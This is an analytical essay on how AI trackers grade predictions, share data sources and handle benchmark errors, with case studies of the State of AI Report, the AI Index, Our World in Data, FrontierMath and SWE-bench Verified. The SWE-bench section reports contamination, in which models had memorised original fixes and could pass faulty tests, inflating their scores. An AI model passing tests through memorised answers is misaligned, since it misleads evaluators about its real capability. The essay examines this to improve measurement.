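Microsoft's demonstration showed that its software could handle training at the scale of 10 trillion parameters. Most readers would take the prediction to mean a finished model of that size, but the State of AI Report doesn't name one.

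The hybrid vision model failed both conditions. It had 475 million parameters, more than the 244 million that would be a tenth of the original model's 2.44 billion. It was also 1.35 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, which means it made about 15% more errors. The State of AI Report's short justification is that the model "almost matched" the target. By the report's own definition, a model that approaches a threshold without crossing it earns a partial.

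The GPT-4 figure works out to 9.3 times Chinchilla's data, not ten. It is also unconfirmed, and Benaich (2023) concedes in *State of AI Report*, "We don't know for sure".

Benaich and Chalmers wrote that the song prediction had already come true in 2023 with "Heart on My Sleeve". An event from before the prediction can't confirm it, and they don't give a chart position for the song. Number 27 in Germany meets neither condition. In March 2026, Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* reported that AI-generated songs by AI-generated artists had entered Billboard's top 100 "for the first time". "Heart on My Sleeve" may fall outside that category, but Science Friday's report makes an earlier top-ten hit seem even less likely.

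The chip prediction is the most serious case, because its wording changed. In the 2023 deck, a large AI company "acquires" a chip company, but in the 2024 scorecard it "acquires or builds" one. Even the broader version is hard to count as met, since raising money doesn't create a company and, according to the scorecard, the large companies "continue to build" their own chips.

The current online scorecard still shows the broader wording as the prediction, though a note beside the grade discloses the change. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' promise never to edit a prediction. Benaich (2024) himself argues against such changes in *State of AI Report 2024*, a web summary of that edition, writing that keeping the original threshold prevents anyone from substituting a broader claim "that is easier to satisfy after the fact".

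Another five hits are doubtful, though a sympathetic reader could defend them:

- **Secret research (2018).** A major institution was supposed to stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. The authors cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and a nondisclosure policy at MIRI, a research nonprofit, but no geopolitical motive for either.
- **Audio tools (2022).** The prediction required 100,000 developers. The evidence is that two companies each claimed more than a million users, and most users of an audio tool may not be developers.
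- **Alignment funding (2022).** The prediction was about organizations dedicated to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The authors count Anthropic, which also develops and sells AI models. A year earlier, they had predicted that Anthropic would become "a third pole of AGI research".
- **Data collection (2024).** Laboratories were supposed to change their practices after court cases began reaching trial. The authors cite a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic and content deals by OpenAI. A settlement pays for past conduct, and OpenAI already had a content deal in 2023.
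- **Open models (2025).** The evidence consists of releases or commitments by Poolside, NVIDIA and Reflection. It doesn't identify a major laboratory that had moved away from open models and then returned to please the government.

Many other hits hold up well. For instance, the State of AI Report predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 did so within months. The Chinese leaderboard prediction is also a fair hit, because it required a lead on only one major leaderboard and the report notes that the lead was limited to web development.

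Changing the doubtful hits to partials gives these rates:

| Reading | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grades | 33 | 13 | 23 | 33 ÷ 69 = 48% | 39.5 ÷ 69 = 57% |
| Six clear cases become partials | 27 | 19 | 23 | 27 ÷ 69 = 39% | 36.5 ÷ 69 = 53% |
| All eleven become partials | 22 | 24 | 23 | 22 ÷ 69 = 32% | 34 ÷ 69 = 49% |

The middle row is the fairest strict reading. It is slightly generous because it gives half credit to the song and the chip acquisition, which arguably deserve none.

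The authors also seem to have become stricter. All six clear cases come from the 2020 to 2023 editions. In the latest grades, they gave only a partial to the prediction about scientific discoveries by AI agents, because experts didn't broadly agree that the reported discoveries were significant. The prediction would have passed easily under the standard that counted "progress in this direction" as a hit. The drop to two hits in 2025 may reflect tougher grading as much as worse predictions. Chance is a less likely explanation, because two or fewer hits out of ten would happen about 4% of the time if each prediction had a 53% chance of success.

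### Grading before the event

In 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to data centers would sway certain US elections in 2026. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) came out on October 8, almost four weeks before the November 3 vote. It graded the prediction as partially correct because opposition had become a campaign issue and critics had won primaries, but the effect on the November results was still unknown. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the prediction first among eleven successes, though it discloses the partial grade.

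The report's October schedule made this almost inevitable, and it had happened before. The 2023 edition predicted that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election. In October 2024, the next edition graded that prediction a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". On the same slide, it graded the prediction of a training run costing over $1 billion a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet - let's give it another year". Neither event had happened, so the report should have given both predictions the same grade or left the election prediction open until after the vote.

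The 2020 edition predicted that NVIDIA's purchase of the chip designer Arm would fail. The report also graded this prediction early, marking it correct in 2021 because the deal had missed its deadline and regulators were investigating. The companies called off the deal in February 2022, confirming the grade.

### Why a hit rate can't show skill

Even with perfect grading, a hit rate wouldn't show how much skill went into the State of AI Report's predictions, because it also depends on how easy they were. A forecaster who gets 20 of 100 long shots right may be more skilled than one who correctly predicts 100 sunrises, despite having a hit rate of 20% rather than 100%. To tell skill from easy questions, readers need to know how likely each event was, or at least how likely the forecaster thought it was.

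The usual way to score forecasts that state probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

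Suppose two forecasters publish the same four predictions, and two come true.

| Event | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happened | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Happened | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Didn't happen | 30% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 4 | Didn't happen | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.065 | | 0.41 |

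On the list, A and B both have a hit rate of 50%. But A knew which events were more likely, while B was so overconfident that B would have done better by always saying 50%. The State of AI Report publishes only the list, so nobody can tell whether its predictions are more like A's or B's.

The State of AI Report replies that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. It adds that predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". The report is right about the coin flip, because whether 33 hits out of 69 is a good score depends on how likely the events were. It would be impressive if their average chance was 30%, since about 21 should then have happened, but poor if the average was 60%, since the expected number would be about 41.

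The State of AI Report doesn't show that the events it predicted were unlikely. Some predictions were that little would change: self-driving cars would stay in development, global AI governance would make limited progress, and challengers would fail to dent NVIDIA's position. All three were hits. The self-driving prediction required only that no company drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the highest figure the report cites is 1.45 million. One new prediction is that US laboratories will launch cyberdefense products, and Benaich writes that he doesn't "see any other way around this", which suggests he considers it likely.

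If the forecasters had privately given each event a 20% chance, they should have expected about 14 hits. Getting 33 would mean that they had badly underestimated the odds or graded too leniently.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, can provide the missing comparison, which is the hit rate to expect without skill. In *2024 ACX Predictions*, a forecaster reported winning 30 of 42 bets, or 71%, at an average price of about 58%. Someone without an edge should have won about 24 at that price. The forecaster cautioned that 2023 may have been a favorable year because little happened outside AI.

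Traders have also bet play money on the State of AI Report's predictions. One market, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, used the prediction's original wording and at one point stood at 31%. Its rules tied the result to the report's own grade, so the price partly reflected how lenient traders expected that grade to be. The report leniently graded the prediction a hit, which gives a 31% forecast a squared error of 0.48 instead of the 0.10 it would get for a miss, and makes traders who doubted the acquisition look wrong. The organizer of Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* also promised to follow the report's rulings, and apologized in advance for any frustration they might cause.

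Numerical forecasts avoid much of this trouble. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which participants predicted models' scores on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch could measure how far the median forecast was from the actual score without having to decide what counts as a breakthrough.

Benaich could fix most of the problem by giving each prediction a probability and asking someone else to grade the results. His website already lets readers vote on the open predictions. If it recorded the votes before the outcomes were known, they would also provide a baseline for judging his accuracy.

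## How trackers draw on the same sources

Benaich takes most of the measurements in the State of AI Report from other organizations. Stanford's AI Index and Our World in Data do the same, often from the same ones. Sometimes one tracker gets a number through another. For example, the credit line for Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* is "AI Incident Database via AI Index".

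| Source dataset | Trackers that use it | Evidence of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list of models | AI Index, Our World in Data | Both name Epoch AI under their charts |
| Arena's ratings | AI Index, State of AI Report | Both name Arena |
| AI Incident Database | AI Index, and through it Our World in Data | Our World in Data's credit line |
| Quid's investment data | AI Index, and through it Our World in Data | Our World in Data's credit line |
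| Company surveys and reports | AI Index (McKinsey), Our World in Data (Microsoft) | Our World in Data names Microsoft; the AI Index's figure matches McKinsey's |
| Papers with Code | Epoch AI, and through it the AI Index and Our World in Data | Epoch AI names it among its sources |
| METR's time horizons | Epoch AI | Epoch AI credits METR's own analysis |

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) may draw on the consulting firm McKinsey, though this is the least certain link. Its adoption rate of 88% for organizations is the same as in McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies. Epoch AI used Papers with Code, a now-closed website that matched research papers with their code and benchmark results, to find models, so the site still affects which older models the AI Index counts.

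A tracker can copy numbers correctly and still change their meaning. Epoch AI takes its time horizons directly from METR but describes a model's horizon as the longest task the model can complete. By that definition, Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, could not complete any 30-hour tasks, but METR's curve predicts that it would complete 37% of them.

### What Our World in Data adds

Our World in Data relies on outside sources more than any other major tracker, but it documents them best. The table lists the sources for some of its main AI charts.

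| Chart | Origin of the data | What Our World in Data does |
|---|---|---|
| Notable systems by type of developer | Epoch AI | Combines types of organization and groups rare combinations |
| Large-scale systems by country | Epoch AI | Counts models by the location of the authors' institutions |
| Private investment in AI | Quid, through the AI Index | Adjusts for inflation |
| Private investment in AI (estimated) | CSET | Adjusts for inflation |
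| Incidents and controversies | AI Incident Database, through the AI Index | Minor processing |
| Adults who use generative AI | Microsoft | Uses Microsoft's world figure |

Each chart has a page with a credit line, the retrieval date, a full citation and often a note on processing. The credit line describes the processing as "minor" or "major".

Even simple processing involves choices. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* groups any combination of organization types with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other". A combination could therefore become a new category when it reaches its twentieth model, even if such collaborations have existed for years.

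The rule for countries is less clear. According to the processing note for Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, one model can count for several countries. The short description mentions only the authors' "primary organization", which suggests one country per model. The processing note is probably the better guide because it describes the calculation in more detail.

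Adjusting for inflation causes the largest visible change. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) uses the US Consumer Price Index because, according to its notes, no price index exists for the things AI companies buy, some of which have become much cheaper. The adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought, but not how much computing power or research it paid for.

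The AI Index's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment comes from Quid. In 2021 dollars, the same estimate is roughly $240 billion, because US consumer prices rose by about 19% between 2021 and 2025. Someone who saw both numbers without knowing which year's dollars each used could easily mistake them for separate estimates.

### How an update reaches the chart

Our World in Data's *ETL steps* describes five stages between a source's file and a published chart. The staff save a copy of the file in case the source changes or deletes it. They convert it to a common format, then standardize country names, check for outliers and calculate anything the chart needs. Finally, they load the result into the chart database and publish it.

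Our World in Data updates most of its datasets once a year, according to its *Auto regular updates*. The AI Index is one of them. Stanford published the 2026 edition on April 13, Our World in Data downloaded the investment data on April 20, and the new series was in its database on April 24. Until then, Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) showed data that ended in 2024.

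Our World in Data's *Automatic snapshot updates* describes a program that checks every day for new data from sources that change more often. If the file differs from the saved copy, the program prepares an update, which a staff member reviews before it goes live.

Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a comparison report from August 30, shows what one update from Epoch changed in eleven days. The update added three Chinese models (MiniMax-M3, LongCat-2.0 and a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters) and removed a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The number of notable models from industry in 2026 rose from 56 to 58.

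The chart of large-scale models gained only LongCat-2.0, which raised China's 2026 count from 9 to 10. The other two new models had no compute estimate. The Qwen model almost certainly used more than the required 10²³ FLOP. Its full name ends in "A95B", which probably means that it uses 95 billion parameters for each token. If so, by the usual formula it would pass the threshold after training on about 175 billion tokens, far fewer than the 35 trillion used to train LongCat-2.0. Epoch hasn't yet estimated the Qwen model's compute, so Our World in Data's country chart undercounts China.

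The update also raised the upper ends of Our World in Data's trend lines for parameters and training data by about 2.5%, but the rounded growth rates printed beside them did not change.

The dates on these charts can conflict. In late November 2026, the page for notable systems by type of developer listed March 12, 2025 as its "last updated" date, but a note beside the chart dated the latest data to November 26, 2026. This is probably because automatic updates overwrite the processed data but keep the dataset's old version label, which is also March 12, 2025. Readers who need a number that won't change can cite one of the dated copies that Our World in Data archives.

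### What happened to 40 American models

The 2025 AI Index used Epoch's data to count 40 notable American models for 2024. The Euronews article *Which country is winning the race to be the world's AI leader?* (Davies, 2025) kept the year and the word "notable" but credited the count to Stanford. Because the article didn't name Epoch, readers had no easy way to find out what "notable" meant.

By September 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) was calling the 40 models "influential". It left the year unchanged, and its map caption still used the word "notable" and credited Stanford.

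In January 2026 Euronews published the number again, much less accurately. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026) wrote in *AI power play* that the United States "has produced 40 AI foundation models", China 15 and all of Europe three. Leaving out the year made an annual count look like an all-time total. The new label, "foundation models", also made the claim false, because Stanford's earlier list of foundation models had credited the United Kingdom alone with 21 since 2019. Batista Cabanas and Heinz may have copied the wording from another publication.

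A page from Fudan University in Shanghai called the models in the AI Index "top-tier" and used them as evidence that the performance gap between the United States and China had narrowed. The United States had 61 models to China's 15 in 2023, and 40 to China's 15 in 2024. But a count of releases doesn't measure performance, and the figures for the two years come from different editions of the index. The label may have come from Stanford, whose web summary of the 2026 report says the United States produces more "top-tier" models, while the chapter says "notable".

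The Next Web (2026) also compared two editions when it reported that China's total had doubled in a year, but Stanford's own text contradicts this.

Governments use the count too. In 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced that the country had placed third in the AI Index, a ranking drawn from Epoch's list.

The loss of context is avoidable. A slide by the investment firm BOND gives its source as "Epoch AI via Our World In Data (5/25)" and states the compute threshold for a large-scale model, so a reader can find the original data and see how old the copy is.

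When publications leave out the original source, copies of one figure can look like separate findings, a problem called circular citation. *The usage paradox*, a slide deck from the technology investor Prosus, lists the AI Index and Epoch AI as two numbered sources alongside charts of patents and notable models. The two may be cited for different charts, but they count as only one source for the number of notable models.

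### One incident database with several totals

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, mostly from the media. *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (Wanyoike, 2025) gives the AI Index's figure of 233 incidents for 2024. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), published less than six weeks later, gives 265 for the same year. Both figures come from the same database, which keeps adding incidents for past years. Our World in Data copied the AI Index's data in April 2025 and didn't replace it until April 2026.

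This 14% difference arises only because the trackers copied the same data on different dates. Readers could mistake it for a difference between two independent counts.

Other publications take their data directly from the database. MIT's *Incident timeline* uses a language model to classify the database's reports, for instance by severity or by risk level under the EU's AI Act. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cited the database for a 50% yearly rise in incident reports from 2022 to 2024. MIT's classification adds information about each incident, but it can't confirm that incidents are becoming more common. If journalists are simply writing more about AI, all of these publications will show a rise.

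A chart's original source can also change while its title stays the same. According to Baselight's *AI Incidents*, a copy of an older Our World in Data dataset, the incidents used to come from another database, AIAAIC. The "C" stands for "controversies", which may explain why the chart's title still includes that word.

### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Suppose *n* trackers estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the true value plus a shared error from the common source and a separate error introduced by that tracker. The size of an error can be expressed as its variance, which is the average of its square if the errors average out to zero. Let the shared error have variance *S* and each separate error variance *V*, and suppose that all these errors are independent.

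Averaging the estimates lets the separate errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to *V*/*n*. The shared error is identical in every estimate, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

variance of the mean = *S* + *V*/*n*

For example, several trackers might estimate a country's share of the world's AI models, all starting from the same list. Gaps in the list typically make the share wrong by 6 percentage points, so *S* = 36. Each tracker's own mistakes typically add an error of 8 points, so *V* = 64. The table compares the typical error (the square root of the variance) with that of trackers that are equally accurate individually but share no source.

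| Number of trackers | Typical error with a shared source | Typical error with no shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 7.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 16 | 6.3 points | 2.5 points |
| No limit | 6.0 points | 0 |

The average of the trackers that use the shared list is no more accurate than the average of about three fully independent trackers (100 ÷ 36 = 2.8), no matter how many use it. If the trackers copy the list perfectly, *V* is zero, and the average of a hundred trackers is exactly as accurate as a single tracker.

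The spread between the trackers' estimates depends only on the errors each tracker adds, so it doesn't reveal an error in the list they share. If the list were wrong by 30 points, the estimates would agree just as closely. Close agreement shows that the trackers made few mistakes of their own, but not that the list is right.

For example, Our World in Data's trend line shows training compute growing 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch gives a rate of about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. These rates don't independently confirm each other because they come from the same database, though they use different selections of models. If Epoch has systematically underestimated the compute of recent models whose details are secret, both rates are too low.

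The same problem affects some comparisons between American and Chinese models. Stanford used Arena's ratings to conclude that the performance gap had nearly closed. According to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*, the 2025 State of AI Report also found that Chinese models had surged ahead "as measured by user preference, global downloads and model adoption". If the preference data came from Arena, they add little to Stanford's evidence. Downloads are more independent evidence, but they measure popularity among developers and cover only open-weight models.

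METR publishes raw results and analysis code, so outsiders such as Nguyen and Fithian could test whether the exponential trend depends on METR's formula. Their work is strong evidence about the formula, but it can't show that the tasks are realistic or that METR timed people correctly, because any reanalysis of the data relies on the same tasks and times.

The close match between METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index is better evidence, since the two use different methods. But if developers train their models mainly on problems that a program can check, both measures could still exaggerate progress on other kinds of work.

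### The case for sharing one dataset

Sharing a source makes sense if the alternative is several bad ones. In the example above, the shared list had a typical error of 6 points. If separate lists each had a typical error of 15 points, trackers would have to average seven of them to get a more accurate result (15 ÷ √7 = 5.7). Few organizations could afford to maintain even one good list.

Epoch's list benefits from regular maintenance. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add entries almost every day and often fill in details such as compute later, while a program updates most citation counts at the start of each month. Entries include notes on how Epoch made its estimates, so outsiders can challenge particular numbers. When Epoch corrects an entry, every tracker that updates its copy gets the correction, whereas seven teams with separate lists would each have to find the mistake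 themselves.

Other trackers can reuse Epoch's data because its open license lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit. Our World in Data lists the AI Index under a stricter license, CC BY-ND, which lets people share the report but not distribute adapted versions. How far that restricts the use of the numbers alone is a legal question, but the license makes the AI Index less convenient for other trackers to build on.

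If everyone relies on one list, nobody has anything to compare it with. A second list can be useful even if it is smaller and worse. Suppose Epoch had 100 notable models for a year, and an independent search found 50, of which 40 were already on Epoch's list. Epoch would then seem to have about 80% of all notable models, which suggests a true total of about 125. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. This method probably underestimates the number of missing models, because both searches would easily find famous ones.

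Such a check could be an occasional search in a few languages by people who hadn't seen Epoch's list. Even without covering every year or country, it would reveal more about the list's gaps than another chart made from the same list.

Investment data already allows a limited comparison, since Our World in Data also publishes CSET's estimates. Its *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) covers 2015 to 2024 in the same 2021 dollars as the Quid series. If the CSET and Quid figures for a year don't match, either the definitions differ or at least one source has missed or misclassified deals. A match would be better evidence than agreement between two charts that both use Quid data, but it wouldn't fully confirm the figures, because both sources probably rely on the same company announcements for many deals.

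## Errors in published trackers and how they were corrected

Trackers that share a dataset also share its errors. The main causes of the documented errors are incomplete source data, faulty test problems, statistical mistakes, and slips in the text or charts.

| Cause | Case | Size | Who reported it | How long it stood | How readers could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Country counts in the 2026 AI Index | South Korea had 8 notable models instead of 5 | South Korea's science ministry | At least ten days | A new data date in a footnote |
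| Test problems | FrontierMath | 147 of 350 problems | Epoch AI | Up to 15 months | A warning, then a new version with a dated log |
| Test problems | SWE-bench Verified | At least 82 of 500 problems | OpenAI | 18 months | An article by OpenAI |
| Statistics | METR's regularization mistake | The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% | METR | At most about a year | A dated log entry and a technical note |
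| Text | AI Index web summary | "Near 100%" for a test on which the best score was 76.8% | No documented report | No documented correction | Comparing the web page with the full report |

### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath is Epoch's own benchmark, and Epoch keeps nearly all of its problems private. According to the wiki-style site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed the original 300 problems (Tiers 1 to 3) in February 2025 and 50 harder ones (Tier 4) that June.

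On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI posted a warning on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores once people had checked the whole set. A month later it released v2. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists how many problems Epoch corrected and removed.

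| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in v2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version. The real limit may have been higher, because some errors may not have affected the expected answer. Two days after the revision, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the top scorer on the corrected Tier 4, with 88%.

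Epoch couldn't convert the old scores, because a model's answer to the old wording of a problem doesn't show how it would answer the new one. It kept the first version available and published v2 scores for some notable models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. This makes sense, since all the models had faced the same faulty problems. The errors therefore undermined claims about how much mathematics AI can do more than claims about which model is best.

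Joining old and new scores in one chart would create a false jump in June 2026. Removing problems can be enough to cause it. A model that had solved 20 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems would go from 40% to 47% (20 of 43) if it had failed all seven removed problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this jump by treating the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both and marks the first "old". But the index's S-shaped curve assumes that a strong enough model will score close to 100%. If the faulty problems kept every model well below that, the old version could make the strongest models look weaker than they were.

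Copies made before the revision are also still available. An archived record for Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) dates from June 11, the day before v2, and describes 300 problems. It records the old chart accurately, but anyone who cites it now is citing scores from the faulty version.

The errors probably lasted so long partly because only twelve of the problems are public, so few outsiders could check the rest. Publishing all of them would have had a different drawback, as SWE-bench Verified shows.

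### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its solution passes a set of hidden tests. Many of the original tests were unfair, so OpenAI helped create a new version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 of the original problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

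In Epoch's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were still invalid. They examined 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extended that rate to other hard problems. They applied strict standards because they wanted an upper limit on the share of invalid problems.

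OpenAI published a larger audit on February 23, 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
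|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a model that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

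The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but even 16.4% is well above Epoch's upper limit of 10%. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best reported score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, which would have left only 2.7 points for honest improvement.

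OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

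This kind of leak, called contamination, makes faulty tests harder to find. A model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test, so anyone who examines only the problems that models fail will miss it. Contamination may be one reason Epoch's estimate was too low.

Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. Unfair tests can therefore make scores on the benchmark too low, while contamination and lenient grading can make them too high, and no single adjustment can correct them.

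OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### What the AI Index reported seven weeks later

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, published on April 13, claims in its first takeaway that performance on SWE-bench Verified "rose from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in a single year. The chart behind this claim shows each year's best model as a percentage of human performance, according to a footnote in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), so the claim doesn't mean that models solved nearly all the problems. The chapter's section on coding gives the actual share of problems solved. The three figures in circulation at the time are easy to confuse.

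| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 100% | AI Index, first takeaway | Best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline |
| 76.8% | AI Index, coding section | Best share of problems solved when all models use the same agent program |
| 80.9% | OpenAI's audit | Best reported share of problems solved |

Stanford doesn't give the value of the human baseline beside the chart. If that value is in the range of the other two figures, it must be roughly 80%.

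Stanford HAI's web summary leaves out the human baseline and reports that performance rose "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated the claim without the baseline. The full report probably included the baseline from the start, because Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out* (2026) mentioned it on the day of publication.

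In the chapter, Stanford HAI warns that contamination can inflate benchmark scores, that many benchmarks are poorly built and that high scores don't always translate into practical usefulness. It also assumes that the results companies report are accurate. But neither these general caveats nor the passage on SWE-bench mentions OpenAI's audit. The passage instead describes SWE-bench Verified as using "human-validated issues to ensure more consistent and accurate grading".

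The timing is a partial excuse, since Stanford's SWE-bench data date from February and a report of more than 400 pages takes time to produce. The claim of progress is also defensible, since OpenAI itself thought the benchmark had given a strong signal of progress after its release. The "near 100%" headline is much harder to defend, because it suggests that AI had almost mastered a test that its makers had just declared unfit for measuring leading models.

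One of the chapter's warnings may contain an error. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, are invalid. (The match with FrontierMath's 42% is a coincidence.) But the chart's vertical axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that are in fact invalid. If so, the 42% describes only questions that a program had already flagged, and the rate for the whole benchmark could be far lower. Some values on the chart, such as 9%, can't be exact shares of 50 questions, so the label may be wrong instead.

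The chapter also has smaller inconsistencies. It gives the best model's score on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, as both 50.1% and 50.6%, and the human score as both 90.1% and 90.7%.

### How Epoch came to call the benchmark flawed

Epoch changed its view of SWE-bench Verified gradually and has publicly explained only part of the change. On February 12, 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's audit, Epoch upgraded its own version of the test, giving models better tools and raising the limits on how much text they could process. Key models scored significantly higher when Epoch retested them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists this upgrade and three minor ones, each with a date and version number.

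By early September, the same page had the label "Flawed" at the top. The changelog has no entry for the label. The page still includes the older estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, which seems too low to justify the label. OpenAI's audit is the most likely reason for the label, and finding so many errors in FrontierMath may have made Epoch stricter.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes formal criteria for withdrawing a faulty benchmark, which would mean advising people not to trust it in a particular context. Epoch's one-word label is less useful because it doesn't specify a context. SWE-bench Verified, for example, may still separate weak models from strong ones even if it can't distinguish among the best. Epoch's list of benchmarks in its capabilities index, which dates from June 2026 or later, still includes it.

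### How trackers announce corrections

Trackers differ widely in how easy they make it to see what has changed.

| Tracker | What readers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Dated log beside the chart; results from TH1 and TH1.1; raw data and code | The size of a correction, which is in a separate note |
| Epoch's benchmark pages | Dated logs, often with version numbers; both versions of FrontierMath | An explanation of the "Flawed" label |
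| Epoch's model database | Log of changes to the documentation | Entries for corrected values |
| AI Index | Dates in footnotes | A list of corrections |
| Our World in Data | Update dates and archived copies | A clear sign of whether an update fixed a mistake or added new data |

METR's log is the easiest to use. Its entry on the regularization mistake is dated, so a reader knows that any time horizon copied before then may be wrong. The log in Epoch AI's model database has only three entries, all about documentation or presentation, so to find out whether Epoch has revised a model's training compute, a reader has to compare old and new copies of the data.

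Corrections to the AI Index are the hardest to follow. The table of contents of the 2026 report has no section for errata, though Stanford HAI invites feedback by email. Stanford has clearly changed the file since publication, because one copy is still dated April 2026 but its suggested citation includes a document number from June. Replacing a file without notice gets the right figure to new readers quickly, but it can make someone who quoted the old figure correctly appear to have made a mistake.

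Stanford also can't replace copies on other websites. The library of Ashoka University in India and EPALE, an EU platform for adult educators, host Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). These copies are a useful record of what Stanford originally published, but a reader who finds one through a search engine won't learn about later corrections.

### What to check before quoting a figure

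A few checks would catch most of these errors:

- **The version and date.** A FrontierMath score needs "v1" or "v2" beside it, and a figure from a PDF should match the publisher's current copy.
- **The unit.** A percentage can be a share of problems solved or a share of human performance. Summaries often drop the difference, so the chart's footnotes are a better guide.
- **Who ran the test, and how.** Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that changing the settings alone moved one model's result between 74% and 80%.
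- **Known faults in the benchmark.** The tracker may not mention them, so it is worth searching for audits by the benchmark's makers and by other users.

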